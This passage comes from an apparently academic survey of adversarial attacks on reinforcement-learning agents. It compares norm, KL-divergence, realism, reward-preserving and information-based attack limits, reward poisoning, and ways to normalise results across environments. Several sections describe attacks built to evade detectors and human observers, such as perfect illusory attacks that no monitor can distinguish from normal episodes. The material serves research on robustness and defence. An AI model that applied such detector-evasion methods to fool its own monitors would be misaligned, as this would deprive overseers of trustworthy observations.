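Even in a small task with known rules, how hard it is to find a minimal attack depends on what is being minimised. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies adversaries whose options at each step depend only on what is happening at that step, as under a per-step budget. It shows that an algorithm can find the most damaging attack in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size), even if the adversary can manipulate states, observations, actions and rewards together. One can then find the smallest sufficient $\varepsilon$ by solving the problem for different values of $\varepsilon$ and narrowing the range. Finding the best defence is harder. If the adversary can falsify observations, even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time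 algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

The minimum number of attacked steps is also easy to compute in a small task, because the adversary only has to keep track of a whole number. Summed size is harder. Suppose the adversary needs to remove 10 points and has three steps to choose from:

| Step | Points lost | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 |

Attacking step A does the most damage for its size, but an adversary that starts there must also attack another step, for a total size of 1.1. Attacking B and C instead has a total size of only 1.0. This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag. McMahan and Zhu used it to prove that maximising reward under a hard limit on total cost is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The same argument applies to a total $L_2$ norm, because the squares of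 the sizes add up.

A minimal attack has to satisfy two conditions, one on cost and one on damage. An adversary can always stay within its budget by doing nothing, but then it won't do the required damage. McMahan and Zhu proved that with two or more limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case, and many tasks are easier. If all the sizes are multiples of 0.1, as in the toy task, only a few totals are possible, and an algorithm can check them all. For finer sizes, McMahan and Zhu round the totals, which gives a policy as good as the best one but may exceed the budget slightly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best value as desired, in time polynomial in the size of the task and the required accuracy.

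One of the ideas behind that algorithm is to keep track of how much value is still required. The same idea gives a direct method for minimal attacks. In a task without randomness or discounting, let $K(s,x)$ be the smallest summed size that keeps the victim's return from state $s$ onward at or below $x$. Then

$$K(s,x) = \min_{\delta}\left[\|\delta\|_p + K(s',\, x-r)\right]$$

where $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state after the victim reacts to $s+\delta$. At the end of the episode, $K$ is 0 if $x$ is at least 0 and infinite otherwise. Starting the toy task with $x = 3$ gives 0.3, the cost of the attack on the bridge. If the next state is random, the adversary also has to decide how to divide the remaining allowance among the possible states.

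### Average return or every episode

In a random environment, the minimum cost depends on whether the threshold applies to the average return, to every episode or to some share of episodes. Suppose an attack on the bridge now works only half the time, while attacks at ordinary steps always work. The number of attacks that the adversary must be able to make in an episode is then:

| Condition | Attacks needed | Method |
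|---|---|---|
| Return at most 3 in half of episodes | 1 | Attack the bridge |
| Average return at most 3 | 5 | Attack steps 1 to 4, and one later step if the victim stays on |
| Return at most 3 in every episode | 7 | Attack seven ordinary steps |

If the attack on the bridge always worked, one attack would meet all three conditions.

"Minimal" can also refer to the average number of attacks per episode or to the maximum in any episode. To get a return of at most 3 in every episode, the adversary could instead attack one early step and the bridge, then attack all six remaining steps if the victim doesn't fall. This takes two attacks half the time and eight otherwise. It averages five attacks, fewer than the seven of the simpler plan, but its maximum is higher.

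If only averages count, the adversary can reduce the attack size further by attacking at random. In the original toy task, where the attack on the bridge always works, attacking it in two out of every seven episodes brings the average return down to 8 at an average summed size of 0.086. Without random choices, the smallest attack that achieves this has a summed size of 0.2. McMahan and Zhu showed that this advantage disappears under a hard limit, where for any policy that makes random choices, some policy without them does at least as well.

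A threshold on the average also requires enough episodes to check it. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in an average of $M$ results. With 99% confidence, the error is at most

$$K\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2M}}$$

where $K$ is now the difference between the highest and lowest possible return. For returns between 0 and 10, this is about 5.1 points after ten episodes, 1.6 after 100 and 0.16 after 10,000.

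## Limits based on detectability or remaining reward instead of norms

In image classification, a norm limit is meant to keep perturbations too small for a person to notice. If no pixel changes by more than 8/255, the perturbed photograph usually looks the same as the original. Norm limits are a less reliable guide to detectability when the target is an agent, because anyone monitoring the agent can compare each observation with earlier ones. Lin and colleagues defended count budgets partly on grounds of stealth, and Liang and colleagues' limit on changes between steps rules out some implausible sequences. Neither limit requires the observations to fit the way the environment behaves.

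A sequence of small changes can contradict the environment's dynamics. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows a norm-limited attack on CartPole that makes the cart seem to jump sideways, which a real cart can't do.

False observations can fit the dynamics perfectly even when they are far from the true ones. Suppose the victim is balancing a pole, and the adversary shows it a mirror image of the true starting position, followed by a simulated episode that starts there and responds correctly to each of the victim's actions. The victim sees a well-balanced pole while the real one falls over.

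### A limit on the change in what the victim sees

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit how much an attack changes the probabilities of the sequences that the victim observes. Let $\tau$ be the observations and actions in one episode, $\rho(\tau)$ the probability of that sequence without an attack, and $\rho_\nu(\tau)$ its probability under adversary $\nu$. The adversary minimises the victim's return subject to

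$$\text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho}\left[\ln \frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 if the attack leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Its formula doesn't include the size of the perturbations.

The divergence limits what any detector can achieve, even one that knows the adversary's strategy. If a detector raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of normal episodes and catches a share $p$ of attacked ones, then

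$$f \ln\frac{f}{p} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-p} \le \text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu)$$

With a false-alarm rate $f$ of 3% and a divergence of 0.1, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. If the divergence is 0, the detection rate $p$ equals $f$, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish attacked episodes from clean ones.

However, evidence builds up over time. If the adversary attacks ten independent episodes in the same way, their divergences add up to 1. A detector that tests all ten together, again with a 3% false-alarm rate, might then catch the adversary up to 69% of the time. An adversary who doesn't know how long the victim will keep watching is safe only if the divergence is 0. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

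Some environments don't allow an undetectable attack. Suppose each step of the ten-step toy task looks exactly the same in every normal episode, so any change reveals the attack. With $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$, the adversary can attack at most 9.5% of episodes, though its perturbations in those episodes can be any size. Even if it reduces their return to 0, the average return only falls from 10 to 9.05.

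The order of the distributions matters. If $\rho$ and $\rho_\nu$ were swapped, any chance of an impossible observation would make the divergence infinite, and the adversary couldn't attack at all.

A norm measures detectability in one simple case. Suppose each reading has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the adversary adds perturbations fixed in advance, and the attack doesn't affect which states follow. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked readings is then $B^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $B$ is the total $L_2$ norm of the perturbations, so limiting one also limits the other. But an attack on an agent usually aims to change which states follow, which breaks the last condition.

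### The price of staying hidden

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a one-step task. The task starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim then chooses between two actions. Without an attack, the victim's average return is 1.

An unrestricted adversary always shows the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0. But the victim now sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and over many episodes it could notice. To keep the proportions normal, the adversary can misreport state 1 every time and state 2 half the time:

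| True state | State shown | Probability | Victim's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | Wrong |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | Wrong |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | Right |

The victim's average return under this attack is 1/6. If wrong actions earn no reward, the right action in state 2 must therefore earn 1/2. The right action in state 1 must earn 2, since $\tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. If the right action earned 1 in both states, the return under the hidden attack would be 1/3.

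With these rewards, the adversary can also accept a small risk of detection in exchange for more damage:

| Share of state 2 episodes misreported | Victim's return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/6 | 0 |
| 75% | 1/12 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.23 |

Franzmeyer and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.11 for the unrestricted attack, half the value from the formula. They may have scaled it differently.

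These attacks all swap the same two observations, so any per-step norm limit allows either all of them or none.

### Norm-limited attacks against a detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave victims in four simulated control tasks a detector trained on normal episodes, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. They compared their illusory attack with Zhang and colleagues' 2021 learned adversary under the same per-step norm limit of 0.2 on normalised observations. The perfect illusory attack had no norm limit.

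| Task | Return, no attack | Learned adversary: return | Learned adversary: caught | Illusory attack: return | Illusory attack: caught | Perfect attack: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 4% | 30 |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 4% | −1,205 |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 2% | 679 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% | 6 |

The detector caught the perfect attack about 3% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms in normal episodes. On Pendulum, the perfect attack did more damage than the illusory attack, which was also subject to the norm limit.

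Cutting the norm limit to a quarter did little to hide the learned adversary, which the detector still caught in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. An attack can be small and do little damage but still be easy to detect. On CartPole, an older norm-limited attack at the tighter limit left the victim with 485 of its 500 points, yet the detector caught it 87% of the time.

The low detection rates for illusory attacks depend partly on the detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the allowed divergence in each task based on this detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch more attacks. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but none of the attacked ones, so a victim that watched for long enough could treat the absence of flags as a sign of an attack.

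In these tasks, they also replaced the divergence of whole sequences, which is very hard to estimate, with the average squared distance between each observation and the one the dynamics would predict from the previous observation and action. This is still a norm, but it measures how far an observation is from what the victim should expect rather than from the true observation.

Ten people also judged short clips of CartPole and Pendulum. They marked 81% of clips with the learned adversary as suspicious, compared with 32% of clips with illusory attacks and 34% of normal ones. This is only rough evidence of what people notice, because there were so few participants and they flagged so many normal clips.

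All of this assumes that the victim doesn't see its true rewards during the attack. An operator who could see the real pole fall would not need a detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested victims with one sensor that the adversary couldn't alter. This helped considerably if the victim had trained against attacks, and an unaltered reading of the pole helped more than one of the cart.

### Realistic images

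Images make the weakness of norms easier to see. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* shows a PGD attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 15/255 in a driving simulator. The noise is obvious, but the pedestrians on the crossing are still visible. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to remove the pedestrians, leaving a clean picture of an empty road. Another version of SHIFT shows the agent a consistent but false series of images in which the car has already passed the crossing.

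SHIFT replaces the norm limit with several conditions:

- A false image is realistic if it is close to some state that the environment can actually produce.
- It is history-aligned if it could follow from what the victim has recently seen.
- A sequence is faithful if the total $L_2$ distance between the false and true images over a recent window stays below a threshold.

The last condition is an episode budget over a short window. It matters if the victim has some independent knowledge of the true state, because the imaginary journey can satisfy the first two conditions and still be far from the real one.

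History alignment is a weaker requirement than a small KL divergence because the next state only has to be possible, so a long run of very unlikely events would satisfy it. SHIFT also doesn't enforce any of these conditions exactly. It approximates realism with the reconstruction error of a network trained on normal images and uses that error to guide the attack, so its low reconstruction error is weak evidence of stealth. However, it also did better than earlier attacks on other measures of image similarity.

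SHIFT cut rewards by more than half in several environments and got past defences that had withstood large norm-limited attacks. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that those defences looked strong because norm-limited noise rarely changes what an image shows.

They also note that the KL approach doesn't scale to images. *CIVA* (2026) adapts the illusory attack to images by penalising the perceptual distance between each false frame and a prediction of the clean one. It also keeps the perturbation within an ordinary norm limit. Two attacks called "illusory" can therefore have quite different restrictions.

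### Leaving some of the reward within reach

An agent can learn to resist attacks by training under them, but only if it can still learn something while being attacked. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when the adversary hides almost everything from it. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing nearly impossible, however long the agent trains. Attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take a safe way round if one exists. Otherwise, attacks on the bridge have to be weak enough for the agent to get across.

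Their limit depends on the best return that is still achievable. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the highest under the worst attack in some allowed set, and $Q^*_\xi(s,a)$ the highest under attack $\xi$. For a chosen share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the attack is admissible if, for every state and action,

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

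If the best achievable return is 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst attack, then $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that a return of at least 6.8 remain achievable. With $\alpha = 0$, the adversary can use any attack in the set.

$\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. If the values under attack are close to the limit, the agent prefers a safer option when it improves the worst case by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the reward it loses in normal conditions. A detour that normally loses 2 points must then improve the worst case by more than 3 points at $\alpha = 0.6$, but by just over 0.86 points at $\alpha = 0.3$. In a small grid world with attacks on the dynamics, the agent reached the goal with $\alpha = 0.3$, while a standard method that plans for the worst case never went to it.

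This limit doesn't remove the need for a norm, because something still has to define the set of possible attacks. If that set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the agent has no reason to prefer a safer route.

In larger tasks, the method chooses the direction and size of each perturbation separately. A neural network estimates the return for 40 possible sizes in the current state, and the method sets the maximum to the largest size whose estimated return is high enough. It then draws the size at random, with a 99% chance of staying below that maximum. The average size before clipping is about 22% of the maximum.

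Schott, Gherbi and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by training an already trained agent for another 30 million steps. Agents trained with a constant perturbation size did well at that size but worse at much larger or smaller ones. Training with sizes drawn uniformly at random gave broader protection. Against the main attack, the agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ beat the agent trained with random sizes at every tested size and without an attack. Against other attacks, some specialised agents were slightly better at particular sizes.

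HalfCheetah is an odd choice for testing the bridge argument, since its episodes don't end when the robot falls. The results also come from one task with three training runs per setting. The algorithm can't compute the true best returns. It uses estimates for a slightly older copy of the agent instead, so the share $\alpha$ isn't guaranteed to remain achievable.

During training, the limit keeps the task solvable. It doesn't measure the adversary's effort, since it may forbid a tiny perturbation on the bridge but allow a huge one in open ground.

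This constraint also doesn't limit the damage to a fixed victim. Suppose an adversary always swaps two observations, and the victim always takes the wrong action as a result. An agent that knew about the swap could reverse it without losing any reward, so the attack would be admissible even at $\alpha = 1$, although the fixed victim might lose all of its reward.

### Information about the true environment

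Lu, Lai and Xu, in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, start from the fact that a victim can reverse such a swap. Their adversary acts during training, and the victim may know its strategy. The environment follows one of several possible sets of transition probabilities, $X$, and the adversary makes the victim see a set $Y$ that may be false. The adversary solves

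$$\min_{p(Y \mid X)}\ I(X;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(X \to Y)\right] \le B$$

where $C$ is the cost of each deception. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is how much the victim can learn about the true environment from what it sees. It is the quantity that the adversary minimises, while the budget $B$ limits the average cost.

One of their examples is a country that wants to hide whether it has strong air defences. Before an opponent sends drones to probe them, the country tosses a coin once to decide whether to put up a defence, and it keeps to that choice until the probing ends. The opponent learns nothing about whether the defences are strong, even if it knows about the coin toss.

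Less information means a higher minimum loss. Suppose every environment has a different best policy, and using any other policy costs more than $g$. The victim's average loss is then at least $gP_e$, where $P_e$ is the chance that the best possible guess about the environment is wrong. A result called Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on $P_e$:

$$H(P_e) + P_e \log_2 |\Omega| \ge H(X) - I(X;Y)$$

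$H(X)$ is the victim's initial uncertainty in bits, $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible environments, and $H(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $P_e$. With two equally likely environments and no information, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 23%, but the true rate is 50% because the victim can only guess.

In their three-state example, the most damaging attack reaches its maximum loss at a budget of 0.711, while the attack that minimises information needs 0.7285. Presenting the first environment as the second uses 1.5 units of budget, and the reverse uses 2. Removing all information takes at least 0.75 units on average, which the attacker achieves by showing the second environment every time. The loss therefore peaks while the victim still has some information, though presumably too little to improve its choice of policy.

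That minimal attack is deterministic, although Lu, Lai and Xu present random deception as the way to stop a victim from reversing an attack. Showing the victim the same thing in both cases works equally well, because what it sees no longer depends on which case is true.

Mutual information and Franzmeyer and colleagues' divergence describe different kinds of ignorance. The victim of a perfect illusory attack doesn't know that anyone has interfered, whereas the victim of an attack that removes all mutual information may know exactly what the adversary did but not which environment it faces.

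### What each limit requires

| Limit | Restricts | Information needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Distance from the true observation | True and false observations, and a scale for each entry |
| KL divergence | Change in the sequences the victim sees | Normal dynamics, the victim's policy and the adversary's strategy |
| Realism and history alignment | Images and transitions that can't occur | Which states can occur, and which can follow which |
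| Reward preservation | Loss of achievable return | Best achievable returns normally, under the worst attack and under the attack in question |
| Expected cost, with mutual information as the objective | Average cost of deception | Probabilities of the possible environments, the adversary's strategy and the cost of each deception |

Checking a norm limit requires only a record of the true and false observations, but checking a KL limit requires estimating probabilities, which quickly becomes harder as observations gain dimensions. For one standard family of estimators, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions. In HalfCheetah, where each observation has 17 dimensions, halving the error takes about 38 times as much data.

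A simple detector can flag any observation that is too far from a learned model's prediction. A less accurate model needs a looser threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets the adversary make larger changes without being detected.

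## Comparing attacks across environments

In 2018, Behzadan and Munir called the metrics in this field "ad hoc and non-generalizable". Some papers reported the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked. Others gave the number of steps an attack needed, the share of perturbations that also fooled a second network, or the average return.

They also described a proposed general measure. The adversary incurs a penalty $\zeta$ for each unit of perturbation, and the victim's robustness is $1/\zeta$ at the largest penalty for which the damage is unacceptable. (They define it with the smallest such penalty, but it has to be the largest, because any lower penalty allows at least as much damage.) The penalty is in points of return per unit of perturbation, so comparing it across tasks requires a common scale for return and one for perturbation.

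### Returns on a common scale

One victim's score might drop from 1,000 to 500 in a game where the lowest possible score is 0, while another's might drop from 21 to 0 in Pong, where the lowest is −21.

| Measure | 1,000 to 500 | 21 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return loss | 500 | 21 |
| Share of the return without an attack | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the possible range | 50% | 50% |

Each measure gives a different verdict: the first drop is much larger, half as large, or the same size.

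A success threshold set as a fraction of the unattacked return does not work when returns are negative. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) defines a harmful perturbation as one that brings the expected return below a fraction of its normal value. Franzmeyer and colleagues' victim normally earned −189 in the Pendulum task. If the fraction is one half, the threshold is −94.5, and the return is already below it without any attack.

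For experiments, Korkmaz uses the share of the range, called the normalised impact:

$$I = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attack}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{floor}}}$$

$R_{\text{clean}}$ is the return without an attack and $R_{\text{floor}}$ is a fixed minimum score for the game. Multiplying every return by 10 or adding 100 to each does not change $I$.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can still change an attack's impact, because episodes may differ in length. In the toy task, the fall from the bridge and seven ordinary mistakes each leave a return of 3, so both have an impact of 0.7. If the victim also earns one point for every step it plays, its normal return becomes 20 and its lowest possible return becomes 4. The fall then leaves a return of 7 and the seven mistakes leave 13, so the impacts become 0.81 and 0.44.

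### The choice of floor

The lowest possible score is easy to find in Pong, but nobody knows it for a robot that can run backwards. The worst attack found so far is always available, but it changes. Sun and colleagues' Ant robot normally earned 5,687 and a step-by-step attack left it with 1,759. Their other results supply two more candidates for the floor:

| Floor | Impact of the same attack |
|---|---|
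| 0 | 69% |
| −872, the return under the learned adversary | 60% |
| −2,580, the return under PA-AD | 48% |

A later, stronger attack therefore makes an earlier one look weaker, although nobody has measured the earlier one again.

A third option is the return of a policy that acts at random. An impact of 1 then means the victim does no better than random, and a higher impact means it does worse. In the game Time Pilot, Korkmaz's figures imply a normal score of about 9,440, and a change in brightness and contrast cut it to 3,180. With a floor of 0, the impact is 0.66. If random play earned 3,500, using that score as the floor would give an impact of 1.05.

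A fixed floor, chosen before the experiment, is the best basis for comparing attacks. The raw scores should appear next to the normalised ones, partly because they expose mistakes. Rotating the image in Time Pilot gave the lowest raw score of the seven changes tested (3,150), but the same table lists its impact as only 0.58. The two figures are inconsistent if the normal score was the same for all seven changes.

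The upper end of the scale matters too when victims differ. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested several Hopper agents with $\varepsilon = 0.075$:

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack | Return loss | Share of own return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 2,434 | 77% |
| PPO trained under constant attack | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 41% |
| PPO with a penalty on changes in behaviour | 3,704 | 1,224 | 2,480 | 67% |

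The second agent looks the most robust by return loss and by share of its own return, because it had learned almost nothing and so had little return to lose. Ranking the three agents by return under attack reverses the order given by return loss. A single upper reference for the whole task gives a better comparison between victims. With the ordinary agent's 3,168 as that reference and a floor of 0, the three agents keep 23%, 0.1% and 39% under attack.

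### The units of ε

The per-step limits below are all $L_\infty$ limits. The Atari limits apply to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the last column converts them to the brightness steps of an ordinary image file.

| Study | Year | Tasks | $\varepsilon$ | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 2021 | Four Atari games | 0.0002 to 0.001 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Kos and Song | 2017 | Pong | 0.001 | 0.26 |
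| Lin and colleagues | 2017 | Five Atari games | 0.007 | 1.8 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | 2021 | Qbert | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | 2021 | Pong | 0.008 | 2.0 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | 2021 | Space Invaders, BeamRider | 0.014 | 3.6 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2022 | BankHeist | 0.031 | 8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2024 | Freeway | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | Walker | 0.05 | – |
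| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | Hopper | 0.075 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 2021 | HalfCheetah, Ant | 0.15 | – |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | 2022 | Hopper, HalfCheetah | 0.2 | – |

The robot studies have settled on the same limits for each environment, and Andam and colleagues still used 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15 for Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah in 2026. The limits in the Atari studies differ by a factor of 250, and by a factor of 40 in Pong alone. At a limit of 0.008, every adversarial method that Qiaoben and colleagues tried in Pong brought the agent's score to −21 or within 0.2 points of it, so results at that limit can't be used to tell which method is strongest.

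A robot's readings include angles, speeds and positions, so researchers usually rescale them, often by dividing each reading by its standard deviation. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.15$ then means 15% of a standard deviation, which depends on how the victim moves. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians in one robot's gait and 0.4 in another's, the same $\varepsilon$ allows errors of 0.03 radians in the first and 0.06 in the second.

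The number of entries also matters because it affects how much total change a per-entry limit allows. HalfCheetah has 17 readings, so changing each by 0.15 adds up to 2.55. An Atari input has 28,224 entries, so changing each by $\varepsilon = 0.0002$ adds up to 5.6, more than twice as much, although the limit per entry is 750 times smaller.

For images, Korkmaz measures perceptual distance, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original and altered images. In the game James Bond, the Carlini-Wagner attack had a distance of 0.26 and left the agent with 285 points, while a change in brightness and contrast had a distance of 0.011 and left it with 45. This measure works across games, but there is no equivalent for joint angles.

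The type of attack can also change which agent looks safer. Two defences against norm-limited attacks gave little or no protection against many simple image changes, and a modest increase in brightness ruined a defended agent's performance while barely affecting an ordinary agent's. There were exceptions, such as blurring the image in BankHeist, which had an impact of 0.98 on the ordinary agent and 0.003 on one of the defended agents.

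### Equal budgets in unequal tasks

Lee and colleagues attacked the motor commands of three simulated robots with the same budgets. On HalfCheetah, even the smallest budget lowered the whole distribution of returns when the adversary did not plan ahead. On Hopper and Walker, the same attack lowered the median return and widened the spread, but left some episodes unaffected. Lee and colleagues suggest that tasks with more motors may be easier to attack, based on a comparison between a different two-legged walker, which had four motors, and a lunar lander, which had two. The number of motors can't explain the difference between HalfCheetah and Walker, which have six each.

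One recommendation is to tune the attack budget and the planning window to the environment. This is sensible for finding a strong attack, but it means the results can't be compared across environments. If every researcher raises the budget until the victim fails, all environments look equally fragile, and the informative result is the budget needed to cause the failure.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, requires the perturbation limit to be small enough that random noise of the same $L_2$ norm has almost no effect on the victim's return. Any serious damage within the limit is then due to the perturbation's direction, not just its size.

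This rule doesn't make different tasks equally hard to attack. If a network's output depends linearly on $d$ inputs, the worst perturbation of a given $L_2$ norm shifts the output about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random one. That factor is about 4 for HalfCheetah and 168 for an Atari input, so the adversary has a much larger advantage over harmless noise in Atari. The rule also sets a larger attack budget against victims that tolerate more noise.

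Random noise is a useful control. In Space Invaders, the average score was 634 without noise and 459 with random noise within Qiaoben and colleagues' limit. Both scores varied by more than 100 points, so the drop is uncertain, but random noise alone may cause some of the damage seen at that limit.

Attack durations also need a common unit. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so an attack on 15 decisions lasts one second with a frame skip of four and a quarter of a second without one. Reporting both the number of decisions and the time they cover lets readers compare such attacks.

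### Limits tied to the range of returns

When an adversary corrupts rewards during training, the perturbation is in the same units as the return, so one scale can serve for both. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit three quantities:

- the change to any one reward
- the sum of the absolute changes in an episode
- the number of corrupted steps in the whole of training, between 0.5% and 20% of the total in the main experiments

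They scale the first two limits to each environment's range of returns, which is the highest expected return minus the lowest. Dividing this range by the maximum episode length gives an average range per step. The cap on a single change must be above that average, because a smaller change might have no effect on learning. The cap for an episode is supposed to be below the full range.

| Environment | Range of returns | Cap per step | Cap per step ÷ average range per step | Episode cap ÷ range |
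|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 5 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Lunar Lander | 1,200 | 4 | 3.3 | 67% |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 200% |
| Acrobot | 400 | 4 | 5.0 | 125% |
| HalfCheetah | 12,000 | 42 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Hopper | 4,000 | 25 | 6.3 | 63% |
| Walker | 5,000 | 25 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Swimmer | 120 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 67% |

The per-step caps differ by a factor of more than 50 in raw points but only by a factor of two after scaling. The episode caps are less consistent. In three of the eight environments, they equal or exceed the difference between the best and worst returns, which they should stay below. In Mountain Car, the adversary may change an episode's rewards by up to twice that difference.

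Scaled limits also depend on the lowest return assumed for the environment. Xu and colleagues use 0 for HalfCheetah, although other adversaries have pushed its return hundreds of points below zero. A lower minimum would widen the range of returns and allow a larger budget.

### Victims that are still learning

If the victim is learning during the attack, its return changes from one episode to the next, so the researcher has to decide when to measure it. Xu and colleagues test the policy after each stage of training, using the true rewards, and take the best result. An attack that ruins a good policy late in training therefore counts as a failure.

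Scoring the victim by its best saved policy is a cautious choice, but it probably makes the victim look better than it would be in practice, because an operator who sees only the corrupted rewards can't tell which saved policy was best. Taking the highest of many noisy test results also favours lucky ones.

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary that wants the victim to learn a particular policy. They measure the average distance between the victim's actions and the target actions throughout training. For motor commands, they divide by the largest possible distance, so the result lies between 0 and 1. This average depends on the length of training. If a victim takes entirely wrong actions for the first 10,000 steps and the target actions from then on, its average distance is 12.5% over 80,000 steps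 but 1.7% over 600,000.

Some agents keep learning after deployment even though their weights are fixed. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies a transformer that chooses each action based on a record of its past actions and rewards, so corrupting the recorded rewards changes its behaviour. In the main experiment, the agent chooses among five options 500 times, and each option has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. The measure is regret, the reward the agent would have earned by always choosing the best option minus the reward it earned.

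Regret also needs a reference point. When the options' average rewards are drawn uniformly, choosing at random gives an expected regret of 167, and always choosing the worst option gives 333. Thompson sampling, a standard learning method, had a regret of 106 under the most damaging attack against it, which is 64% of the regret from choosing at random and 32% of the regret from always choosing the worst option.

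The symbol $\varepsilon$ also means different things in different papers. Sasnauskas and colleagues use it for the share of steps with corrupted rewards, while Xu and Singh use it for the average distance from the target actions.

### Several attacks per victim

A comparison between victims can depend entirely on the choice of attack. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used six attacks on each Hopper agent. One of these, the critic attack, uses the victim's value estimates, and another, Robust Sarsa, learns a separate Q-function for the victim.

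| Victim | No attack | Critic | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| PPO with Pattanaik and colleagues' training | 2,755 | 2,681 | 1,219 | 291 |
| ATLA | 2,559 | 3,497 | 2,329 | 976 |
| ATLA with memory and a penalty on changes in behaviour | 3,291 | 2,073 | 2,244 | 1,772 |

ATLA has the highest return under the critic attack, higher than its own return without an attack, and it narrowly leads under Robust Sarsa. Under the learned adversary, the version with memory has by far the highest return. The second agent beats the ordinary agent under the first two attacks but does worse under the third. A fair comparison uses each victim's lowest return over all the attacks.

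The attack trained against a victim isn't always the one that harms it most. In Sasnauskas and colleagues' experiment, Thompson sampling had a regret of 94 under the adversary trained against it and 106 under one trained against their defended transformer. The defended transformer had a regret of 24 under the adversary trained against it and 39 under random corruption. In a separate test, an adversary that adapted to the agent's past actions raised the defended agent's regret from 23 to 88.

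Trying many attacks and reporting the strongest creates a small bias. Suppose six attacks all leave a true average return of 1,000, and each measured average has a standard error of 80. The lowest of the six measurements will average about 900. Choosing the strongest attack on one set of episodes and measuring it again on a fresh set removes this bias.

The attacks also need comparable resources. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack on a classifier the same number of passes through the network. A comparison of attacks on agents also has to count the training of a learned adversary, which can take many episodes with the victim.

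### Damage at several budgets

Xu and colleagues trained Hopper agents with two algorithms, SAC and TD3, while corrupting rewards. Their action-evasion attack picks an arbitrary action in each state and lowers the reward whenever the agent takes it. Their action-inducing attack lowers the reward for every action except the arbitrary one. Once the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions, the adversary rarely has to intervene. The table shows the average return of the best policy learned:

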